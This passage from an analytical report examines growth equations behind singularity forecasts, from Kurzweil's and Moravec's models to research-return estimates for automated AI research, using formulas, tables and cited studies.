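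Odlyzko and Tilly reached the same rule in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law and a better estimate* (2005), published the same year as the appendix. They argued that n² greatly overstates the value of a communications network and that such overestimates help explain the failures of the dot-com and telecom booms. Van Hove (2016) traces the rule to Zipf's law, under which a person's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows like ln n, reaching about 7.5 for a thousand contacts and about 8.2 for two thousand. Van Hove notes that the rule's proponents did not support it with data from real networks.

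*Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) tested several such rules on two companies, using annual revenue as the value of a network and monthly active users as its size. For Facebook from 2004 to 2020, the typical error of the n·log n rule was 14.3% of the range of revenues, compared with 5.7% for n² and 2.6% for n³. A rule that made revenue proportional to the number of users did almost as well as n·log n, with an error of 14.8%. The ranking was the same for Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, although the errors of n² and n³ were larger.

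However, revenue is a poor measure of what a network is worth to its users, because it can also rise when a company sells more advertising or adds new services. Between 2018 and 2019, Tencent's revenue rose from $45 billion to $54 billion while it lost about 20 million monthly users. No rule in which value depends only on the number of users, and rises with it, can explain that. The revenues of these two companies offer no support for n·log n, but they don't show that n³ is the true law either.

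Even a well-supported rule about how much a network is worth to its users would not by itself justify Kurzweil's equation, which describes how fast knowledge grows. To connect the two, he has to treat pieces of knowledge like users who benefit from one another, and then assume that the benefit appears as new knowledge about computers. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil extended the logarithmic rule from networks to databases, but he did not explain the link to the speed of discovery.

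Kurzweil seems to have chosen the term partly for the result it gives. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that he preferred this form to raising knowledge to a power greater than one because it avoids an infinite value and produces the double exponential growth he already saw in the data. This is a reasonable way to find a candidate equation, but it means the equation is not independent evidence for double exponential growth.

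The outcome also depends on the exact form of the term. If the effect grew as n², as in Metcalfe's law, the equation would contain W² and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. Moravec got the same outcome with a much smaller change. He squared the logarithm and obtained exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Kurzweil's finite result therefore requires the logarithm to be raised only to the first power, and his comparison with the internet is far too loose to establish that.

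### The curve fitted to twentieth-century machines

Kurzweil's forecasts for computing do not depend on either derivation. They come from the fitted formula introduced earlier, written here in terms of S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6·(20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The 2001 version has "A13" in place of the year, evidently a cell in the spreadsheet where Kurzweil did the calculation. In the appendix, he introduces the formula by stating only that twentieth-century computing data match it.

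The formula's numbers are easier to understand as heights above a floor. In the distant past, the first term approaches zero, so S approaches 10^−11 calculations per second. In 1900 the curve is six powers of ten above this floor, at 10^−5, or about one calculation a day. By 2000 it is 20.4 powers of ten above it, at 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion calculations per second. The ratio of these heights, 20.4/6 or 3.4, is also the factor by which the relative growth rate increases in a century. Differentiating the formula gives

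g = 0.169 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Relative growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 17% | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 31% | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 57% | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 million billion | 76% | 0.9 years |

The growth rate doubles about every 57 years. This is far slower than the doubling every decade that Kurzweil claims for the absolute rate of technical progress in general.

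The curve mostly agrees with the doubling times Kurzweil gives in words. Its average doubling time is 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950, where he says three, and 2.0 years between 1950 and 1966, as he says. But in 2001, when he wrote that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, the curve's doubling time was still about fourteen months, and it does not reach one year until 2015.

Kurzweil defines "growth rate" differently, as the factor by which S multiplies in a year. On this curve, that factor is about 1.18 in 1900, 1.36 in 1950 and 1.77 in 2000. He writes that this rate grows slowly but "nonetheless exponentially". Strictly, only the logarithm of the factor, which is the relative growth rate g, grows exponentially.

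The acceleration in the formula depends heavily on the floor, 10^−11, which has no physical meaning. Suppose Kurzweil had set it at 10^−20 and kept the same values of S for 1900 and 2000. The heights above the floor would be 15 and 29.4 powers of ten, and the growth rate would slightly less than double over the century instead of rising 3.4-fold. The two curves would differ most near the middle of the century. In 1950 the alternative gives ten calculations per second for $1,000, about nine times as many as Kurzweil's curve. His estimate of the acceleration therefore depends on the prices and speeds of mid-century machines, and on which machines he chose to include.

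In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil noted that his data for 2000 and later years assumed the kind of calculation used in neural networks, which he thought was at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional calculation. The formula has no jump at 2000 to reflect this change. He estimated that a factor of a hundred equaled about six years of progress, but on his fitted curve a hundredfold increase from 2000 takes between seven and eight years.

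### What the fitted curve implies for the model

The fitted curve has the same mathematical form as the model with growing spending, but Kurzweil did not derive it from the model. He did not measure c₁, c₂ or c₃, and their individual values cannot be determined from the curve because only their product affects the growth rate. If time is counted from 1900, that product would have to be 0.169 a year to match the curve.

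The curve does determine c₄, however. In the model, the growth rate of computing power per dollar rises exactly as fast as spending. On the curve, that rate rises by 1.2% of its own value each year. If both are right, spending on computing grew by only 1.2% a year, so it roughly doubled between 1945 and 2005.

This contradicts Kurzweil's own account of an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars a year. If spending grew anything like that much, his equations would make computing power accelerate far more sharply than it does on his curve. The model can therefore explain why growth might speed up, but not the amount of acceleration he found.

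One way to repair it is to assume that extra spending adds less and less to the pace of discovery, by replacing N with N raised to a power below one. If spending had grown by 10% a year, for example, the power would have to be about 0.12, so doubling the money spent on computing would raise the growth rate by only 9%. Another way is to assume that discoveries become harder to make as knowledge accumulates, by raising W to a power below one instead.

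## What research returns and resources must be like for growth to keep speeding up

Kurzweil's model with growing spending assumes that doubling knowledge doubles the pace of discovery for a given amount of spending. A more general equation drops that assumption:

dW/dt = cNW^φ

Here N is the resources devoted to research, c is a constant, and φ, the returns exponent, describes how existing knowledge affects new discovery. If φ is 1, as Kurzweil assumes, doubling knowledge doubles the number of discoveries a year, and the relative growth rate stays the same. If φ is 0.5, doubling knowledge brings only 41% more discoveries a year, so the relative growth rate falls by 29%. If φ is 1.5, doubling knowledge brings 2.8 times as many discoveries a year, and the relative growth rate rises by 41%.

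### Three kinds of growth from one equation

Suppose N grows at a constant relative rate n. Dividing the equation by W gives the relative growth rate of knowledge, g = cNW^(φ − 1). Since the growth rates of the factors add up, g itself grows at the relative rate

n + (φ − 1)g

The n term is the contribution from growing resources. The other term is the effect of accumulated knowledge, which slows growth if φ is below 1 and speeds it up if φ is above 1.

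With φ below 1, the drag increases as g rises, until it cancels the push at g = n/(1 − φ). Growth can speed up until it reaches that level, and from then on knowledge grows exponentially. With φ equal to 1, there is no drag, so g grows exponentially at rate n and knowledge grows doubly exponentially. With φ above 1, faster growth makes g rise faster, and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date.

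For any φ other than 1, the full solution is

W^(1 − φ) = W₀^(1 − φ) + (1 − φ)(cN₀/n)(e^(nt) − 1)

where W₀ and N₀ are the starting values. When φ is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at the date

T = (1/n)·ln[1 + n/((φ − 1)g₀)]

where g₀ is the starting growth rate of knowledge. W is then infinite, because it has a negative exponent.

In the table, knowledge starts at 1 and grows by 5% a year, and resources also grow by 5% a year. Each cell gives the level of knowledge, followed by its relative growth rate.

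| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| 10 | 1.8 (6.2%) | 1.9 (8.2%) | 2.2 (12%) |
| 20 | 3.5 (7.3%) | 5.6 (14%) | 50 (96%) |
| 40 | 18 (8.8%) | 595 (37%) | infinite since year 22 |

When φ is 0.5, the growth rate approaches 10% and stays there. Growth accelerates in all three columns for the first ten years, and the levels are close together.

If resources stopped growing, the growth rate of knowledge would keep falling forever with φ at 0.5 and stay at 5% with φ at 1. With φ at 1.5, knowledge would still become infinite, but after 40 years instead of 22.

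A φ below 1 only partly repairs the mismatch between Kurzweil's equations and his fitted curve. The growth rate on that curve rises by 1.2% of its value each year. If spending on computing grew by 10% a year, the formula for the growth of g gives a φ of 0.48 in 1900 and 0.85 in 2000, so no constant φ fits the whole century. With φ fixed at 0.5, for example, growth would have levelled off at 20% a year, far below the 57% on the curve in 2000.

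### When success attracts resources

So far N has grown on its own. The simplest way to include Kurzweil's feedback from success to resources is to make N proportional to W^ε, where ε measures its strength. The equation becomes

dW/dt = kW^p, with p = φ + ε

The total exponent p now determines how growth behaves, as φ did when resources were constant. Growth slows down if p is below 1, is exponential if p equals 1, and reaches infinity at a finite date if p is above 1.

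This is why Sandberg objects that any feedback from knowledge to spending would give Kurzweil's model a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil sets φ at 1, so any positive ε takes p above 1. In this family of equations, permanent double exponential growth therefore requires φ to be exactly 1 and knowledge to have no effect on resources.

How much this matters depends on the size of ε. Suppose φ is 1, knowledge starts out growing by 5% a year, and resources grow only through the feedback. If each doubling of knowledge raises resources by 1%, knowledge becomes infinite after about 1,400 years. If each doubling raises resources by 10%, this takes about 145 years, and if each doubling also doubles resources, it takes 20 years.

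A φ slightly below 1 is equally hard to notice at first. With φ at 0.99, no feedback and resources growing by 5% a year, the growth rate of knowledge rises from 5% to 55% in fifty years, compared with 61% under the exact double exponential. It eventually levels off at 500% a year. So a growth curve could stay close to a double exponential for decades without meeting either condition exactly.

Kurzweil cannot rely on that defence, because he attributes the computer industry's enormous growth to better computers. An ε large enough to explain most of that growth would bring the infinity much closer. His equations then fail to support his conclusion that growth rates remain finite, and he has to appeal to physical limits instead.

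Sandberg describes an older model of world population by the economist Michael Kremer, in which φ is 1 and the resource is people. Better technology feeds more people, and more people make more discoveries, so population and technology both become infinite at a finite date. Several authors found that hyperbolic growth fitted historical population well, but population has fallen behind such curves since about 1970, so the feedback can evidently weaken after operating for a very long time.

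The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff assumed that spending on AI stays constant, while the computing power each dollar buys grows faster as machines join the computer science community. If this spending at first adds one human community's worth of machine researchers each year, the effective community becomes infinite in about 4.5 years. With a hundredth of the money, it takes about 21.5 years, only 17 years longer, because the feedback in the model is so strong.

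### Whether a double exponential needs fine-tuning

The case for two exact conditions assumes that discovery depends on a power of knowledge. If growth follows W·log W instead, as in Kurzweil's network equation, it is double exponential without any exponent having to take a special value. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests a mechanism that would produce this form. Suppose W is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log W because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Multiplying that contribution by the number of researchers gives a total proportional to W·log W.

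Ord concedes that this leaves only a narrow zone, and that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of it. Suppose each researcher's output also falls in proportion to W^(−0.1), a modest drag. With W starting just above 1, the growth rate would rise until the number of researchers had increased about 22,000-fold, and then fall towards zero. So the logarithm removes the need to choose an exponent, but growth is double exponential only if no power law, even a weak one, multiplies the logarithm.

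Sandberg reports that some economists have defended an exponent φ of exactly 1. They require that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time and cannot have been zero at a finite date in the past. With constant resources, only φ = 1 meets both requirements. Sandberg replies that a growth equation need not hold for all time. A model with a singularity may describe several decades well and then stop applying, so its behaviour at the extremes is a poor reason to exclude it.

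### Returns to research in the economy and on chips

The economist Charles Jones proposed a growth model in 1995 that most recent work on AI uses as its starting point. In its usual notation,

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

where A is technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work: if it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery. The positive number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this report's notation, φ is 1 − β and N is L^λ.

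Because β is positive, φ is below 1, so a constant number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the exponential rise of technology to population growth, which technology had made possible.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors measured research effort directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling chip density on Moore's schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about four decades, research effort therefore grew by roughly 7% a year, while density grew by about 35% a year. If λ is 1 and growth is steady, n/(1 − φ) must equal 35%, so φ is about 0.8. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite the same study for values of φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

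This is evidence against Kurzweil's φ of 1 in the industry he cares about most. It doesn't rule out lasting acceleration, because better chips could raise research effort enough to make up the difference. With φ at 0.8, p exceeds 1 if each doubling of chip density raises research effort by more than about 15%. Past growth cannot show whether this happens, because the steady pace of Moore's law would look the same whether better chips caused all of the growth in research effort or none of it. In the first case ε was 0.2 and p was exactly 1, and in the second ε was 0 and p was 0.8.

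### Returns to research on AI software

AI that does research would be an unusually direct feedback, since better software would increase the number of researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, on a fixed stock of computers C. If A is now the efficiency of the software, the machines supply research labour equal to C times A. Substituting this for L in Jones's equation gives

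dA/dt = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β)

The feedback exponent ε is therefore λ, and the total exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Many papers on AI report the ratio r = λ/β instead. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, r is above 1 exactly when the total exponent is above 1, and growth is then hyperbolic. But r and p differ in size. If λ is 1 and r is 2, for example, β is 0.5 and p is 1.5.

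Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain r with an imaginary research team. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so the first doubling takes 2 months. The same computers can then run two systems. If the next doublings need 6 and then 18 papers, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they need 3 and then 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued without limit, all the doublings together would take 8 months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of systems writing them.

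Empirically, r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Researchers can therefore estimate r before AI has automated anything, using human research as a guide. The table gives estimates for several kinds of software, including some that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected from other authors.

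| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Language models, mainly cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Eth and Davidson |
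| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | not given | Eth and Davidson |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also imply that ideas for AI software get harder to find much faster than ideas for chips. With λ at 1, φ is 1 − 1/r, so an r of 1.4 corresponds to a φ of about 0.3. Eth and Davidson quote earlier estimates of about 5 to 7 for the r of computing hardware, which correspond to a φ of 0.8 or slightly more. Software could accelerate despite its lower φ because, once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce without any new factories.

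Eth and Davidson estimate that r for AI software is roughly 1 to 4. Their range is higher than most of the measurements because it includes two adjustments based on judgement: up to a doubling for improvements that multiply one another, such as better training combined with better prompting, and about another doubling for new abilities not counted in efficiency figures. They then lower it to 0.5–2 to allow for a fixed stock of hardware, so the range again includes the threshold.

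### What the estimates leave out

That cut responds to the most serious problem with the historical estimates. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, who used it to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. If discoveries came from the extra experiments, counting only researchers overstates labour's contribution, and growth in AI researchers alone would achieve less than the historical estimates suggest.

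Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers could run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some algorithms only work at large scale, and past researchers may have picked the easiest ideas at each new scale. With hardware fixed, researchers could not keep moving to larger scales, and nobody has measured how much of past progress depended on that.

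Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises another objection to using past growth rates. A huge increase in researchers working in parallel may not produce results as fast as the conventional calculation implies. This corresponds to a lower λ in Jones's equation, and the λ that held while human teams grew gradually may not hold for millions of AI workers running at once.

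*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the model is something of a lower bound on growth. Its equation represents progress as more researchers of the same quality, but AI systems could also use their research to become cleverer.

Tadepalli argues that quantity cannot always replace quality in research. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one leading researcher, which he finds implausible. In his own model, research consists of many tasks that all need doing. For growth to keep speeding up, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, because otherwise people hold up the rest of the work. It must also become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because each new task spreads the fixed stock of computers more thinly.

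Each condition has its own r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Their natural logarithms are 0.92 and 0.86, and the ratio of the first to the second gives an r of 1.07. For new tasks, he estimates an r of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. That estimate relies on AI time horizons. A time horizon is the time skilled people need to do tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people.

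When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty. Both conditions held in none of the cases in the fifth with the slowest progress, and in 85% of the cases in the fifth with the fastest. The model also omits computing power for experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection about hardware.

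### The feedback at its present strength

These values of r apply once AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They put the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

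The actual figure appears to be lower. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. The authors think the engineers' figure is too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to grow.

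This comparison is sensitive to the assumed return. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in inputs, that would raise the return from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting that computing as a research input would lower the return.

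The exponents may also change as the easiest improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% of its ideal efficiency, so AI can at most double the code's speed. If AI speeds up only such parts of the work, growth accelerates for a while, and then the parts AI cannot improve determine the pace.

Feedback through hardware and the wider economy can add to the total. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines research in several industries with the money that higher output provides for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The result shows how several weak feedbacks can together exceed the threshold. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research,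 which is the least certain step.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that feedback through software alone would sustain acceleration, 65% for feedback through chip technology and 80% for feedback through chip production. These figures are the research group's judgements, but their order fits the evidence that chip research has had higher returns than software research. AI researchers were more cautious about a related question in a survey cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their median probability of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 20%.

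### How long resources can keep growing

Kurzweil's double exponential requires N to grow exponentially for as long as the acceleration lasts. Spending cannot grow at the pace of a boom for that long. Suppose the largest technology companies together spent $700 billion on computing in one year and raised the sum by 80% every year. World output is roughly $120 trillion today, and their spending would reach a tenth of that in under five years and all of it in under nine. If world output grew by 5% a year, spending would take less than a year longer to equal it. One of the main arguments against acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues list is that AI companies could "run out of GDP" before productivity grows fast enough to pay for further investment.

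Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, φ determines whether growth keeps speeding up. Suppose N then grows by 3% a year. With a φ of 0.8, the estimate for chips, growth would settle at 15% a year, which means doubling about every four and a half years instead of every two, as in Moore's law. With a φ of 1, growth would keep speeding up, but the growth rate would take 23 years to double.

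Running out of money would not by itself stop an acceleration in software, since that needs only a fixed stock of computers and a p above 1. The limit would also rise if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, but there is little sign of such growth so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for much of their spending, so for now N depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn.

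## When accelerating growth reaches infinity at a finite date

If knowledge follows dW/dt = kW^p, it becomes infinite at a finite date whenever p is above 1. That rule doesn't cover equations that are not power laws, such as Kurzweil's W·ln W. A more general test covers every equation of the form

dW/dt = f(W)

where f(W) is the absolute rate of growth at each level of knowledge.

### Adding up the time

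At level W, knowledge grows by f(W) a year, so a small gain dW takes dW/f(W) years. Adding up these times from the starting level W₀ gives the time needed to pass every finite level:

T = ∫ dW/f(W), taken from W₀ to infinity

If the total approaches a finite value, the integral converges and W becomes infinite at time T. If the total grows without limit, the integral diverges and W is finite at every date. Mathematicians call this the Osgood condition. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states it as necessary and sufficient, provided that f is smooth enough and positive at every level from W₀ upward. If f falls to zero at some level, growth never gets past it. *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019) extends the condition to equations with an added disturbance.

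The table applies the test to four functions. W starts at 2 in each row, and a constant in front of f makes the first doubling take one year.

| f(W) | First four doublings (years) | Time to infinity | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 1, 1, 1 | never | exponential |
| W·ln W | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 | never | double exponential |
| W·(ln W)² | 1, 0.33, 0.17, 0.10 | 2 years | exponential of 1/(T − t) |
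| W² | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | 2 years | hyperbolic |

With W·ln W, in the second row, the first 1,023 doublings take ten years, and W keeps doubling without reaching infinity at any finite date. Squaring the logarithm, as in the third row, fits infinitely many doublings into two years, so W reaches infinity by then.

W reaches infinity on the same date in the last two rows, but in the fourth row more of the growth comes at the very end. By year 1.8, W has doubled nine times in the third row and only about three times in the fourth.

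The test also applies to growing budgets. Suppose dW/dt = N·f(W), where resources N depend only on the date. W then becomes infinite when the total resources spent since the start equal the integral. If the integral diverges, no finite total is enough. Budgets that grow independently of W can therefore make W become infinite sooner, but not if it would otherwise stay finite. This is why W stays finite in Kurzweil's spending model.

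This test is not enough for equations in which growth depends on the past as well as the present. Ichida studies growth driven by earlier levels, with older levels counting less. In one example, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, though it would not grow at all without this dependence on the past.

### A criterion based on doubling times

The integral is also the sum of all future doubling times, so a list of doubling times can replace the formula for f. Growth is double exponential if doubling times shrink by a fixed factor per year, and hyperbolic if they shrink by a fixed factor per doubling.

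Suppose a quantity takes four years to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 years and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 years, at which point the quantity is infinite.

If the current doubling time starts at four years and falls by 10% a year instead, it is down to about three weeks after 40 years. The quantity has then doubled 158 times but is still finite. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the doubling time falls by a smaller percentage during it. The total time for all the doublings therefore has no limit.

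In a power law, each doubling takes 1/2^(p − 1) times as long as the one before. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, p is about 1.15.

Growth at the rate W·(ln W)² fits neither pattern. Its doubling times shrink by a smaller and smaller percentage, yet they add up to a finite total. Shrinking by a fixed percentage is therefore sufficient but not necessary for growth to reach infinity at a finite date.

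### Moravec's models of people and computers

Moravec's 1999 models show how an infinity can arise once computers contribute to research. He chose units that make all the constants equal to 1 and began with V = e^W, where V is computer speed and W is knowledge, so each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. He then varied who produces the knowledge.

| Source of new knowledge | Equation | Computer speed V |
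|---|---|---|
| People only | dW/dt = 1 | e^t |
| Computers only | dW/dt = V | −1/t |
| Both | dW/dt = 1 + V | 1/(e^(−t) − 1) |

The first row is ordinary exponential growth. In the other two, Moravec measured time so that the infinity occurs at t = 0, which makes earlier times negative.

With computers only, f(W) is e^W, and the integral of 1/e^W from the starting level upward is 1/V₀. Computers that start twice as fast therefore reach infinite speed in half the time. Moravec noted that this curve might look exponential around t = −1, even though computing speed is about to become infinite.

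The combined model is the most realistic of the three. The relative growth rate of V is 1 + V, where people contribute the 1 and computers contribute the V. While V is tiny, growth looks like Moore's law. Computers contribute as much as people when V reaches 1, at t = −ln 2, and V becomes infinite after exactly one more doubling time of the people-only model. If people alone could double computer speed every two years, V would become infinite two years after computers matched people's contribution. If people stopped working at that point, it would take 2.9 years.

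The integral shows how much Moravec's weaker relationships between V and W delay the infinity. With computers only and W starting at 0, the infinity arrives after 1 unit of time if V = e^W, after 2 units if the exponent is the square root of W, and after 24 units if it is the fourth root of W.

Moravec then dropped exponentials. If each computer's power and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge (W), total computing power is V = W². With people still contributing, dW/dt = 1 + W². The solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. He had expected milder growth from such relationships. He already knew that V = W produces only exponential growth, so the threshold for reaching infinity in finite time had to lie between W and W². He found the equations in that range hard to solve, and guessed that growth just short of the threshold would be "non-computably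 rapid".

### The threshold

By 2003 he had found a way to approach the threshold. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, which is 2 when n is 1 and gets closer to 1 as n grows. Starting from W = 1, the equation

dW/dt = W^((n + 1)/n)

has the solution

W = (n/(n − t))^n

This solution becomes infinite at t = n. With an exponent of 2, that happens after 1 unit of time; with 1.1, after 10 units; and with 1.01, after 100. As n increases, the solution approaches e^t and the time to infinity grows without limit. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 produced a singularity at all, but any exponent above 1 turned out to be enough.

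Between W and every higher power of W there is still room for logarithms. Moravec tried

dW/dt = W·(1 + ln W)^q

If y stands for 1 + ln W, this equation becomes dy/dt = y^q, which is the earlier problem with y in place of W. When q is 1, this is Kurzweil's network equation, and W grows double exponentially. When q is above 1, y becomes infinite at a finite date, and so does W. For q = 2, W is exp(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

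Adding a logarithm of the logarithm gives triple exponential growth, and the same threshold applies to the power of the new factor. Moravec continued the pattern and wondered what an endless product of such factors would be. He imagined a function barely faster than linear and only infinitesimally short of a singularity, but the product is infinite for every W above 1. For large k, the kth factor exceeds 1 by about 2/k, and these excesses shrink too slowly for the product to converge. The endless product therefore can't be used as a growth equation, although every finite product keeps growth finite.

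### Kurzweil's reason for rejecting exponents above 1

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge discussed exponents between 1 and 2 in an exchange published in 2003. Kurzweil found it difficult to justify theoretically why knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to its size raised to a power above 1. As Sandberg quotes him, he preferred to split the growth into components. In his network example, the number of users contributes an exponent of 1, and the value of the network to each user contributes a logarithm.

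Moravec's W² is likewise a number multiplied by a value per unit, in his case the number of computers by the power of each. The only difference is that his second factor grows in proportion to knowledge, while Kurzweil's grows as the logarithm of knowledge. Kurzweil's method would therefore also give an exponent above 1 if his second factor grew as even a small positive power of knowledge. He would need evidence about that factor to rule this out.

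His other reason, that a finite world cannot hold infinite knowledge, also rules out exponential and double exponential growth beyond some point. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram object one metre across can store. A store that starts with one bit reaches this limit after 143 doublings. In the earlier example, the double exponential reaches it in year 39, and the hyperbola reaches it just before becoming infinite in year 40. Because both curves reach the limit at about the same time, the limit is no reason to prefer one of them for the years before.

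### Solomonoff's artificial researchers

The simplest argument that computing speed could reach infinity at a finite date needs no calculus. Suppose researchers double computing speed every two years until human-level computers take over the research. Two years later, the computers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, takes this wording from Yudkowsky, names the idea "Solomonoff's law" and considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity.

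Solomonoff's own model is more detailed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts at the point when machines have become as capable as human computer scientists. C is the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, and equals 1 at the start. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start (Solomonoff calls it x). Spending on artificial researchers, R, stays constant. The model has two equations:

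dC/dt = R·V

d(ln V)/dt = A·C

In the first, constant spending adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the relative growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. With only the original community, V would double every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the change in V for each researcher added:

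dV/dC = A·C/R

Adding this up from C = 1 gives V = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R). Putting that into the first equation leaves one equation for C:

dC/dt = R + A(C² − 1)/2

For large C the right-hand side grows like C², so the integral converges for any positive R. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community. The table gives the results in years.

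| R | Community doubles | Grows tenfold | Grows a hundredfold | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 21.4 |

Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for the last column, and Sandberg's survey repeats these values. Each is about a tenth of a year too high, perhaps because Solomonoff solved the equation numerically in steps.

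His example for R = 0.1 was spending ten million dollars a year when machines equal to the whole community would cost a hundred million. He did not expect growth to reach infinity, remarking that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within the eleven years. In the model, growth reaches a hundredfold six weeks before the end of that period.

By then, however, the cost of computing would be halving every two weeks. Solomonoff recognised that the continued fall in cost was the critical assumption, because past falls had required radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. His equations also assume that improvements never get harder to find, but Bloom and his co-authors found that improvements in chips do get harder to find.

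But harder discoveries alone do not remove the infinity. Suppose dV/dt = A·C·V^φ, with φ = 0.8, the estimate for chips. For R = 0.1, the time to infinity then rises from 11.0 to 14.6 years. Even a φ just above zero leaves an infinity, because better computers add researchers and let further spending buy more of them. A limit on how quickly anyone can turn a discovery into a working machine would undermine the model much more easily.

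### What an infinite solution means in a finite world

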